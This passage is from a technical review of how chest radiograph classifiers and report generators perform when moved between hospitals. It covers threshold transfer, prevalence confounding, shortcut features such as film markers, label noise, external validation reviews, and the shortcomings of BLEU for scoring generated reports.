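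### The same threshold on different patients

The negatives also determine what a threshold does, as the audit's 16 threshold transfers show. The researchers had set each model's threshold to catch 95% of the 600 tuberculosis cases in the TBX11K training images. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity:

| Model | TBX11K validation | Shenzhen | Montgomery | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 93%, 16% | 93%, 76% | 97%, 86% | 98%, 35% |
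| MedSigLIP | 92%, 48% | 87%, 75% | 91%, 94% | 94%, 42% |
| BioMedCLIP | 94%, 27% | 85%, 53% | 88%, 74% | 91%, 28% |
| OpenCLIP | 96%, 3% | 98%, 4% | 93%, 8% | 93%, 10% |

Small samples add uncertainty to the results of the 12 transfers that fell short of 95% sensitivity. For example, MedSigLIP found 53 of the 58 tuberculosis cases in the Montgomery dataset, or 91%, and would have reached 95% with three more. The interval around its sensitivity, 85% to 98%, includes the 95% target.

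The specificities differ far more. The medical models have much higher specificity on Shenzhen and Montgomery, where every negative is a normal radiograph, than on the two datasets whose negatives include sick people. A hospital that chose MedSigLIP because it cleared 94% of the healthy people in Montgomery would find that it clears under half of a mixed group. One of the four successes, CheXficient on VinDr-CXR, is misleading for the same reason. At that threshold, the model cleared 1 of the 210 pneumonia patients and none of the 73 with tumors, even though its pretraining data included VinDr-CXR.

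When the threshold was set by specificity instead, the models missed most tuberculosis cases. A threshold with 95% specificity on the TBX11K training images kept that specificity in 11 of 16 transfers, but sensitivity was between 0% and 45%.

### Nearly perfect at home

The audit tested single-source training directly with a conventional classifier, whose AUROC fell from 0.999 on TBX11K to 0.629 on both Shenzhen and Montgomery. Its training set had 480 images of people with tuberculosis, 2,400 of healthy people and 2,400 of people who were sick but didn't have tuberculosis.

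This classifier's negatives did include sick people. Its task abroad was also easier, since it only had to tell tuberculosis from normal lungs. CheXficient and MedSigLIP scored above 0.90 on both external sets with no further training, so the images were not unusually hard. Varied negatives from one source were evidently not enough, though we cannot tell from this experiment what the classifier relied on instead.

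Removing possible duplicates and retraining raised the external scores only to 0.733 for Shenzhen and 0.678 for Montgomery, still 0.27 and 0.32 below the internal score. The researchers had found no identical files across the collections, but a looser comparison of the images' appearance flagged 313 images. The original classifier scored 0.633 and 0.627 on the external images that remained, so the gain came from retraining, not from an easier test. This is odd, because shared images normally inflate external scores, and removing them should lower those scores. Luck probably explains part of the gain. The researchers trained the classifier five times with different random starting points, and on each external set two of the five runs got worse after the removal.

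Across the five original runs, which used different random starts, the standard deviation of the AUROC was about 0.001 on the internal test set, TBX11K, but 0.075 on Shenzhen. Models with nearly identical internal scores can therefore perform quite differently on outside data, and the internal scores can't be used to choose among them.

### Pneumonia in Guangzhou's children

The most popular chest X-ray dataset covering only pneumonia comes from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. According to *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, it has 5,856 images of children aged one to five, of which 4,273 (73%) show pneumonia and the rest are normal. It has plenty of pneumonia cases, but they all come from one hospital and a narrow age group.

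In *NeuroPlast*, Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on it and reported 97.9% accuracy in cross-validation. Accuracy fell to 79.5% on normal and viral pneumonia images from another public collection, the COVID-19 Radiography Database. Sensitivity on those images was 99.4% and the AUROC was still 0.949, but specificity was only 59.4%.

If these figures are right, the model still ranks patients well, but its threshold is too low. It catches nearly every case but also labels four in ten healthy people as sick. The three percentages are consistent only if about half of the external images showed pneumonia. In a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia, only about one in five alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. In principle, the hospital could fix this by raising the threshold.

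The high share of pneumonia images in training is one likely reason for the false alarms. When 74% of training images show pneumonia, as in the public training portion of this set, a model without any correction starts from odds of nearly 3 to 1 in favour of the disease. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it will call pneumonia even when the image is almost three times as typical of a healthy child as of a child with pneumonia. *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* (Neo, 2026) found the same bias toward pneumonia on Guangzhou data alone. A classifier trained on a copy of the set reduced to 28 by 28 pixels had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 71% at a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold would have given 91% specificity at 95% sensitivity.

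Other datasets show similar behaviour, though not always in the same direction. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on one large public dataset and tested on another typically kept their sensitivity but lost specificity. However, one trained on the NIH data and tested on MIMIC-CXR had 0.1% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, so it called almost everyone healthy.

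There are two reasons to distrust the Guangzhou figures. Vaussenat and colleagues report that the 97.9% figure came from a training schedule they designed after their standard one failed on this dataset, where some runs ended up classifying every image as pneumonia. Under a rule they applied equally to all their datasets, accuracy was 92.5% and varied widely between cross-validation runs.

The second problem is more serious, because the classifier had probably trained on most of the sick children in its "external" test. Vaussenat and colleagues describe the COVID-19 Radiography Database as coming from Qatar and Bangladesh, but that is where its compilers worked. Chowdhury and colleagues, who built it, took viral pneumonia images from a set on the data-sharing site Kaggle that contained 1,345 of them. The public training portion of the Guangzhou set also has 1,345 viral cases, and *On the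 Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* lists the Guangzhou collection as a source of the database. This overlap would explain the 99.4% sensitivity, and it means that the AUROC of 0.949 is not good evidence that the classifier still ranks images well at another hospital. The specificity is more informative, because so many false alarms suggest that a good share of the normal images came from sources it had not trained on.

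The same doubt arises about another favourable result for Guangzhou-trained models, though this one cannot be checked in the same way. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* uses a separate collection of 3,050 images as an independent test. These may come from the *COVID19, Pneumonia and Normal Chest X-ray PA Dataset*, which also has 3,050 pneumonia and normal images, drawn from a Kaggle repository and from NIH data. Kaggle also distributes the Guangzhou images, so anyone relying on the test would first have to rule out an overlap with the training images.

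Ranking also gets worse when the external images clearly come from somewhere else. Neo's classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on its own test set and 0.75 on 1,000 images from a mostly adult American collection. This was a severe test because the training images were tiny and came from children. The American subset was also artificially balanced between pneumonia and normal cases.

Age can't be the whole explanation. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models*, Cheng, Starosolski and Subramanian (2024) took a network trained on 731,075 adult radiographs and adapted it to detect pneumonia using 5,641 children's X-rays from a private collection. The adapted network had an AUROC of 0.81 on the Guangzhou children but 0.52, barely better than guessing, on children from a hospital in Vietnam. By their measure of distance between datasets, the private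 collection was further from the Vietnamese children than from a set of adults. Removing printed text from the images, enhancing the contrast in the lungs and adding a round of training without labels raised the AUROC to 0.92 on the Guangzhou children and 0.70 on the Vietnamese children.

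## What happens when a classifier trained at one hospital is tested at another?

The network that Cheng and colleagues adapted to children's X-rays ranked pneumonia cases well in Guangzhou but barely better than chance in Vietnam. Researchers have studied such failures systematically since 2018, mostly in image classifiers, whose scores are easy to compare between hospitals. Most of these classifiers were trained on tens of thousands to nearly 900,000 images, far more than OpenI holds, so the studies show how a change of hospital affects performance even when training data are plentiful.

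### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether a radiology network works on patients from other hospitals. They used 158,323 frontal radiographs from three hospital systems: NIH, Mount Sinai and the Indiana network behind OpenI. At NIH and Mount Sinai, they assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to deciding when to stop training and 20% to testing. They kept all of OpenI for testing.

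Their classifier was a DenseNet-121, a standard network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs. They shrank each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels and trained the network on nine findings, although they were interested only in pneumonia. One version trained on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai test combined | OpenI test |
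|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Five of these figures come from tests at hospital systems that supplied no training images, and three of them are significantly lower than the matching internal score. The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse on the other hospital's patients, and the pooled model scored 0.815 on OpenI, compared with 0.931 internally.

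The two models that seemed to perform as well on another hospital's data as on their own did so only on OpenI, where 39 pneumonia cases are too few to rule out a real drop. The NIH model scored 0.725 on OpenI, close to its 0.750 on NIH data, but the 95% interval for the OpenI score runs from 0.644 to 0.807.

Zech and colleagues also simulated a screening programme, choosing a threshold on each test set that caught at least 95% of its pneumonia cases. On OpenI, the Mount Sinai model then correctly ruled out pneumonia in 9% of the patients without it, and the pooled model did so in 23%. A real hospital would have to choose its threshold without knowing which patients had pneumonia, so it might do worse. The predicted probabilities were also poorly calibrated at other hospitals. A well-calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1, but the slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at NIH and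 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

### Ranking patients by hospital

The pooled model scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. It scored higher on the combined set than on either part because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's, so the hospital an image came from was a good predictor of its label.

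To measure how much, Zech and colleagues built a trivial model that ignored the radiograph and gave each image its hospital's pneumonia rate as a score. Its AUROC on the combined test set was 0.861. The figure follows from simple counting. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of other images that come from NIH. A random pair of one sick and one healthy patient is ranked correctly if the sick one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and it counts as half if both are from the same hospital. This gives

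$$\text{AUROC}=ab+\tfrac12\big[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\big]=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

The published results imply that *a* was about 0.92 and *b* about 0.80, and their average is 0.86.

The 0.931 partly reflects the model's ability to tell one hospital's patients from another's, which has no clinical use. The pooled model's 0.815 on OpenI should instead be compared with its scores within each training hospital, and it was no lower than those. The pooled model also scored higher on OpenI than either single-hospital model, though the intervals overlap. The natural data therefore give no evidence that pooling two hospitals hurt the model in Indiana, but they show that a model can score far higher on a pooled internal test than within any one hospital.

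### Recognising the hospital from the image

The pooled model received only pixels, so it could use a hospital's pneumonia rate only if it could identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital a radiograph came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%). For OpenI, it was right for 737 of 771 (95.6%), perhaps because it had fewer than 3,000 Indiana images to learn from.

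The most conspicuous clue to an image's source was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. Cropping it out would not have been enough. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Differences in exposure, processing or file compression could leave traces all over an image. Later, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reported that a classifier could tell four large public collections apart almost perfectly, even though the researchers had kept only one type of frontal view.

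A network can also learn to tell which department within a hospital took a radiograph. One separated Mount Sinai's inpatient radiographs from its emergency ones without error in 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues inspected the images and found that the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images were archived with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A model trained and used in the same hospital could therefore still learn to predict pneumonia partly from which machine took the picture, and it would lose that advantage when the hospital replaced its machines.

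Zech and colleagues tested whether a network that can be trained to identify a hospital also relies on that ability when detecting pneumonia. They changed the prevalence of pneumonia and kept everything else as similar as they could.

### Changing only how common pneumonia is

They drew five training and test cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of every cohort, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. They kept prevalence equal between men and women. The table adds the AUROC that ranking patients by hospital alone would achieve, calculated with the formula above.

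| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | OpenI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals, the internal and external scores were practically the same. As the difference in prevalence grew, the internal score rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia.

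The reason is visible in the score that an ideal classifier would give. If an image *x* reveals its hospital *h*, where a share π*ₕ* of patients have pneumonia, the odds of pneumonia are

$$\frac{P(\text{pneumonia}\mid x)}{P(\text{no pneumonia}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_h}{1-\pi_h}\times\frac{p_1(x\mid h)}{p_0(x\mid h)}$$

The second factor is the evidence from the lungs, meaning how much more typical the image is of that hospital's pneumonia patients than of its other patients. The first factor depends only on the hospital. In the most unequal cohorts, it is about 110 times as large at the high-prevalence hospital as at the low-prevalence one, so a radiograph from the low-prevalence hospital needs evidence 110 times as strong to get the same score. In the natural NIH and Mount Sinai data, the ratio is about 43. When prevalence is equal, the ratio is 1 and recognising the hospital does not help the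 model.

An Indiana radiograph comes from neither of the hospitals used for training, but features that resemble one or the other, such as a marker or a shade of grey, will still affect the network's prediction. These features are unrelated to pneumonia in Indiana, so they add noise to the ranking. The network may also learn to rely more on these easy clues than on the subtle signs in the lungs.

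The evidence is stronger for the first half of this account than for the second. The internal gains are large and significant. The OpenI score falls with each increase in inequality, from 0.732 to 0.641, which fits the explanation, but the intervals for those two scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The paper's significance tests compare each model's internal score with its OpenI score, not the five OpenI scores with one another, and 39 cases would be too few to distinguish most of them.

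### When the same word means different things

Mount Sinai's pneumonia cases were also defined differently, because its labelling program counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, an earlier version of the study, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) checked the program on 122 reports labelled by hand. The program found 34 of the 41 pneumonia reports and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. Some of the drop between Mount Sinai and NIH may therefore come from this difference in definition.

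*On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) attributes poor transfer mainly to differences in labels between datasets. The researchers trained DenseNets separately on four large collections: NIH, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and PadChest from Spain. They tested each model on the other collections and on OpenI, for up to 18 findings. Cardiomegaly, edema and effusion transferred best, and atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema and hernia transferred reasonably well. Infiltration, a loose term for a hazy area in the lung, transferred worst, and its ranking was inverted between PadChest and NIH. For pneumonia, the NIH model did poorly on the other collections, and the other models did poorly on NIH but well elsewhere.

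A change of scanner could worsen predictions for some findings and not others, since an enlarged heart stays visible after an image is shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, while a small nodule may not. This casts doubt on Cohen and colleagues' reasoning that if differences in the images were the problem, findings would not split into a majority that transfer well and a minority that behave erratically.

The relabelled images are better evidence, because the image stays the same and only the reader changes. Radiologists relabelled thousands of NIH radiographs for a Kaggle competition. For pneumonia, the old and new labels agreed with an F1 score of 10%, where 100% means that the two sets of positive cases are identical. Part of this gap comes from differing definitions, since the radiologists marked lung opacity and Cohen and colleagues counted every opacity as pneumonia. In a Google relabelling project,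 three readers were not unanimous on 10% of images for airspace opacity and on 6% for a nodule or mass.

OpenI has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues counted 68 pneumonia cases among 3,267 images, whereas Zech and colleagues counted 39 among 3,807. The smaller set has more cases, so the two groups must have used different labels for the same patients. Researchers who report an AUROC for pneumonia on OpenI may therefore be scoring their models against different labels.

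Two models can also score well without having learned the same thing. Cohen and colleagues compared the yes/no answers of models trained at different hospitals, choosing each model's threshold on the test data so that poor calibration could not explain a disagreement. In some pairs, both models had a high AUROC for a finding but often disagreed about individual patients. Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed much more, at 75% to 86% after correction for chance.

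Cohen and colleagues concluded that a hospital should treat a model's output as specific to its training data, as "NIH pneumonia" or "Stanford pneumonia", and might show a radiologist the answers of several models side by side. They also advised against training on a hospital's own data, because the model would adapt to local habits that may not match what is in the image. But if a hospital's doctors act on reports written by its own radiologists, a model that shares those radiologists' habits may have some value, although it will also share their mistakes.

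### COVID-19 and the corner of the film

Early COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case of confounding by prevalence. In collections like Chowdhury and colleagues', the prevalence was 100% in one source and 0% in the other. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined data in the same way to see what a model trained on it learns. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study (Allen School, 2021).

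The first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, taken mostly from journal figures and websites, with the NIH collection. The second, meant to be a fairer test, combined 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from hospitals in Spain's Valencia region with negative images from PadChest, which comes from the same region. A DenseNet trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. A model trained on the second dataset also did well on new images from it and badly on the first, which surprised the researchers. The Spanish COVID-19 and negative images came from different years and partly from different hospitals, and these differences were evidently enough to cause the drop.

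DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Using simpler networks did not close it. Neither did counting a Spanish patient as positive only if the radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with clear lungs did not explain the gap.

They then edited the radiographs to find out what the model was using. In one pair of images, they swapped the left/right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and almost none of these swaps had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image raised the odds about 700-fold, because the COVID-19 images tended to show the shoulders there.

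They also found that some shortcuts work at other hospitals, so external tests can miss them. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals about as well as at the old ones. If more men than women in both places have COVID-19, a model that detects men will do better than chance in both. Zech and colleagues gave a similar example. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so a model can learn to detect the tube, do well in tests at every hospital, and miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who most need the diagnosis. A good external result is therefore weaker evidence if the second hospital treats and X-rays its patients in the same way as the first.

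### How often scores fall

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between 2015 and early 2021, that tested an algorithm both internally and externally. The studies covered 86 algorithms, nearly half of them for the chest, according to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, Ridley's news report on the review. The external score was lower than the internal score for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). It was at least 0.05 lower for 42 of them, including 21 for which it was at least 0.10 lower. For another 40, the two scores differed by less than 0.05, and for the remaining 4, the external score was at least 0.05 higher.

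So classifiers usually lose a moderate amount of performance rather than collapsing as in the COVID-19 study. The reviewers looked for study features associated with a larger loss and found none. This may be partly because the external test sets were much smaller than the development sets, which makes scores noisier. Only three of the studies collected any data prospectively.

*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, found 77 that allowed a comparison of internal and external performance. Performance fell by 6% on average at external sites, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In all these reviews, part of the drop may come from inflated internal scores, for instance because researchers chose the model version that happened to do best on their own data. Selective publication could bias the figures in either direction. For example, a group with an embarrassing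 external result may not publish it.

A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), reported a median AUROC loss of about 0.03 and specificity losses of up to 24 percentage points, but it covered only six studies, all of CT or MRI scans. The largest loss came from testing a neck-fracture detector on older patients, 50 with fractures and 50 controls. The review also lists a study of the nasopharynx under prostate cancer, so its figures need some caution. As in the chest X-ray work, the neck-fracture model kept its sensitivity (85% and 86%) but lost specificity.

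### Stanford's models at NIH

Some classifiers have performed nearly as well at a new hospital. Stanford ran a public competition on its CheXpert collection in which teams submitted their models' code, so the organisers could rerun the models on other images. In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tested ten of the leading models on 420 NIH radiographs without further training. The models' average AUROC over five findings was 0.897, compared with 0.924 on Stanford's test set.

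They also found that, at the radiologists' level of specificity, the models had higher sensitivity than the radiologists for atelectasis (75% against 65%), cardiomegaly (62% against 49%) and effusion (81% against 76%), and about the same sensitivity for edema and consolidation. None of the models had a tuberculosis label, so the researchers used the consolidation score instead, and the models averaged 0.851 on the Shenzhen and Montgomery collections. The classifier that Akhtar and colleagues trained on tuberculosis images from a single dataset reached 0.629 on each. Training on a broad range of patients from one large hospital seems to have helped more than training on the right disease in a narrow dataset.

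These were favourable conditions. All ten models came from the top of a 94-entry leaderboard, and each was an ensemble that averaged the outputs of 8 to 32 networks. The NIH sample included at least 50 cases of each finding according to the original labels, so it did not resemble the hospital's ordinary mix of patients. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the NIH images to match the radiologists, so the test shows that the models' ability to rank images transferred, but it doesn't show that a threshold set at Stanford would have worked.

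The following year, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, used the same 420 images to deal with a question that other external tests usually leave open: whether the second hospital's patients are simply harder to diagnose. They scored radiologists as well as eight competition models at both hospitals. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random yes/no answers and 1 for perfect ones:

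| | Stanford | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five findings: radiologists | 0.568 | 0.537 |
| Average of five findings: models | 0.570 | 0.578 |
| Cardiomegaly: radiologists | 0.566 | 0.492 |
| Cardiomegaly: models | 0.643 | 0.517 |
| Consolidation: radiologists | 0.359 | 0.455 |
| Consolidation: models | 0.336 | 0.551 |

The models' score on cardiomegaly fell by 0.126, but the radiologists' score fell by 0.074 on the same images, so more than half of the models' drop could be due to harder cases or stricter labels rather than a failure to generalise. Both the models and the radiologists improved on consolidation. Five of the eight models did significantly better on average than the radiologists at NIH, and none did significantly worse.

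The comparison is imperfect because different radiologists read the two sets and the coefficient depends on how common a finding is. *CheXternal* and *CheXpedition* also share a research group, a source of models and an external test set, so they amount to roughly one piece of evidence. That evidence is still useful because, without a human benchmark, a drop in performance between hospitals can reflect both the model's weaknesses and harder cases, and few of the studies in the reviews make it possible to separate the two.

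### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies disagree sharply on how well classifiers transfer between hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* tested seven networks trained on NIH data and found AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.92 at NIH but 0.48 to 0.54, about chance, at Stanford. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) also used NIH data for training and tested at Stanford, but its DenseNet-121 had an average AUROC of 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford over the same eight findings.

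The two studies used different labels and selected patients differently, but that can hardly explain a gap between 0.5 and 0.8. The chance-level results look anomalous. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two versions of the same network design, scored 0.590 and 0.880 when trained at Stanford and tested in Spain, and the researchers trained each network only once. Five of the seven networks trained in Boston also scored within 0.02 of chance at Stanford, although the same program had labelled both collections. A difference in how the datasets store or scale their images could produce results like these. That would still be a real hazard for a hospital installing such a model, but the hospital could find and correct it.

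Chapagai and colleagues also tested on 3,000 radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi, and there the DenseNet's average rose from 0.829 to 0.893 over ten findings. They attribute the rise to better labels, since five radiologists had labelled the Vietnamese images by consensus and a program had extracted the NIH labels from reports. The size of the effect is plausible. Suppose a share α of the patients labelled positive don't have the finding, a share β of those labelled negative do, and the errors are unrelated to the model's scores. A model with a true AUROC of *A* will then have a measured AUROC of

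$$A'=0.5+(A-0.5)(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

A true score of 0.893 would be measured as 0.829 if about one in six of the positive labels at NIH were wrong. Differences in label quality can therefore make a model score higher or lower at another hospital than at its own, even if it performs equally well at both.

*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, of a commercial system trained on 874,858 radiographs from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. Its average AUROC over nine conditions was 0.994 at Siriraj and 0.970 on 5,992 images from 13 other Thai hospitals. That drop is small, but it means the model wrongly ranked 3.0% of pairs of images with and without a condition, up from 0.6%. Its average sensitivity fell from 92.4% to 82.2%, so the share of cases it missed more than doubled. The developers, who sell the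 system, trained it only on good-quality images of adults standing in the radiology department. They left out portable bedside views, which made up most of Mount Sinai's images. The average over 13 hospitals can also hide a bad result at one of them.

Other recent tests are harder to interpret than they first appear. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction...* (2026) reports that pretraining on unlabelled images from two sites raised the AUROC for pneumonia at a third by about 0.095. The three sites were NIH, CheXpert and RSNA. But RSNA is the Kaggle competition set, whose images come from NIH, so the held-out site was a different hospital only when it was CheXpert, which comes from Stanford. The study also tried to make the network unable to recognise the site, which reduced the site information in its embeddings and sometimes helped, but not reliably.

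*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on rare findings, compared models on Spanish images similar to their training data and on 79 external NIH images. The NIH images covered six findings, including scoliosis and bullae (air pockets in the lung), and apparently included no healthy patients. The organisers warn that the difference in scores cannot be attributed to the hospital alone, because the NIH images were not a random sample and the measure depends on how common each finding is.

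The networks have changed little since 2018. Chapagai and colleagues used DenseNet-121, as Zech and colleagues had, and the Thai group used it with additions. The better rankings come more from larger archives, more careful labels and the choice of findings than from network design. Pneumonia, the only finding that Zech and colleagues scored, is among those that transfer worst.

Researchers have also become stricter about thresholds. Zech and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues and *CheXpedition* all used the test data to help choose them. Chapagai and colleagues instead set a threshold for each finding on NIH data and kept it unchanged at Stanford, as a hospital without its own labels would have to. Their DenseNet's sensitivity fell from 42% at NIH to under 1% at Stanford for edema (1 of 121 cases), and from 41% to 14% for cardiomegaly. The model still ranked patients well for both findings,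 with AUROCs above 0.82. For other findings, sensitivity rose. A second network, a vision transformer, detected 50% of atelectasis cases at NIH and 70% at Stanford, so lowering every threshold by the same amount would not fix the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues recommended checking which parts of an image a model relies on before using it. The usual tool is a heatmap that highlights those parts. Heatmaps can reveal habits such as relying on film markers, but in the study by Chapagai and colleagues they were of little use for catching individual mistakes. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the DenseNet's heatmap fell within the abnormality 58% of the time, compared with 89% for a radiologist's mark. The model's confidence was a better guide to whether a positive call was right, and adding heatmap information never improved the AUROC over confidence alone by more than about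 0.01. In Hanoi, adding it made the DenseNet's mistakes harder to detect, because heatmaps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more mistakes at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

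## What does a model learn from one hospital's reports?

Classifiers return a score for each finding, so moving them to another hospital affects them through differences in the images and labels. A VLM that writes reports also learns how the training hospital's radiologists write. Radiologists describe most patients in nearly the same words, and a model can learn those words without learning much about radiographs.

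### The usual normal report

A report generator learns to predict the next word in a radiologist's report. *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 76% of the sentences in OpenI describe no abnormality, so a model trained on OpenI mostly practices describing normal findings.

By Zech and colleagues' count, only 3.7% of OpenI's frontal images show fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). When the model reaches the point in a report where radiologists comment on this, the odds before it looks at the image are therefore about 26 to 1 in favour of "no pleural effusion". If the model always adds the most probable words, a common setting, it will report an effusion only when the image is more than 26 times as typical of patients with fluid as of patients without it. Unlike a classifier, it has no operating threshold that users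 could lower. A model that reads images poorly will rarely find such strong evidence, so it will write the normal sentence for nearly everyone.

Some of the wording in a hospital's reports has no basis in the image. Radiologists write "again" or "decrease" when they compare a radiograph with an earlier one, and a model that receives a single image can learn only how often they do so. In *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2024) describe one group that made learning easier by deleting such words from the training reports. Wang and colleagues object that the edited reports no longer match clinical practice, where doctors need to know whether a pneumonia is improving.

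### What a missed finding costs

Researchers have long scored generated reports with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared words. Let *p*ₖ be the share of all runs of *k* consecutive words in the generated report that also occur in the radiologist's report, *c* the length of the generated report and *r* the length of the radiologist's. Then

$$\text{BLEU-4}=\min\!\left(1,\,e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

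The first factor lowers the score of a report that is too short. BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs. Here is an invented patient with a small effusion:

| | Report | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | | |
| Model A | The heart is normal in size. The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 0.81 | 0.74 |
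| Model B | Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. Clear lungs. Minor effusion on the left. No pneumothorax. | 0.15 | 0 |

Model A misses the effusion but scores 0.74 because 16 of the 17 words in its report also appear in the radiologist's. Model B's report is entirely correct but scores 0 because it has no three consecutive words in common with the radiologist's. If model A writes the same report for nine more patients, all healthy and all described by the radiologist in exactly those words, it averages 0.97 over the ten patients despite missing the only finding among them.

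The same happens with real reports. Pino and colleagues show an OpenI patient with an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs. A stock report gets a BLEU score of 0.56 for this patient, although two of its three sentences are wrong. It calls the heart normal and the lungs clear, and is right only in ruling out a pneumothorax and an effusion.

### Reports written without the image

If a stock report can score well, a trained generator should at least beat it. Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, made this comparison on 2,775 OpenI studies. They trained three generators designed by other groups and tested them on 250 studies, repeating the experiment with five random splits. Two of their baselines did not use the radiographs. One gave every test patient the training report with the best average score. The other joined the most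 frequent words in the training reports along common word pairs, which produced ungrammatical nonsense.

They also measured diagnostic accuracy. A program extracted 14 labels from each generated report and each radiologist's report, and accuracy is the share of labels that agree. Finally, they shuffled each generator's reports among the test patients, so that everyone received a report written for somebody else:

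| | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.358 | 0.105 | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| MRA | 0.322 | 0.094 | 0.874 | 0.875 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.364 | 0.107 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| One training report for everyone | 0.437 | 0.130 | 0.910 | |
| Frequent words joined together | 0.508 | 0.115 | 0.743 | |

The single report beat all three generators on BLEU and on accuracy. The generators did better on two other word-based scores, one of which gives less weight to phrases that appear in every report. The single report has an advantage as a baseline because Babar and colleagues chose it to maximise the score, but the shuffling test does not depend on a baseline. If a generator had used the image, assigning its reports to the wrong patients should have lowered its scores. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant for any generator.

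The accuracies are high because most labels are rare. Pino and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.915 on OpenI by giving every image the same normal report, but the AUROC was 0.500. Their two trained generators had AUROCs of 0.505 and 0.508.

Babar and colleagues also reported results for normal and abnormal patients separately and found that the baseline still performed well in both groups. That analysis is less convincing because they counted about 70% of the reports as normal, while the NLM's annotators marked 41% of the collection as normal.

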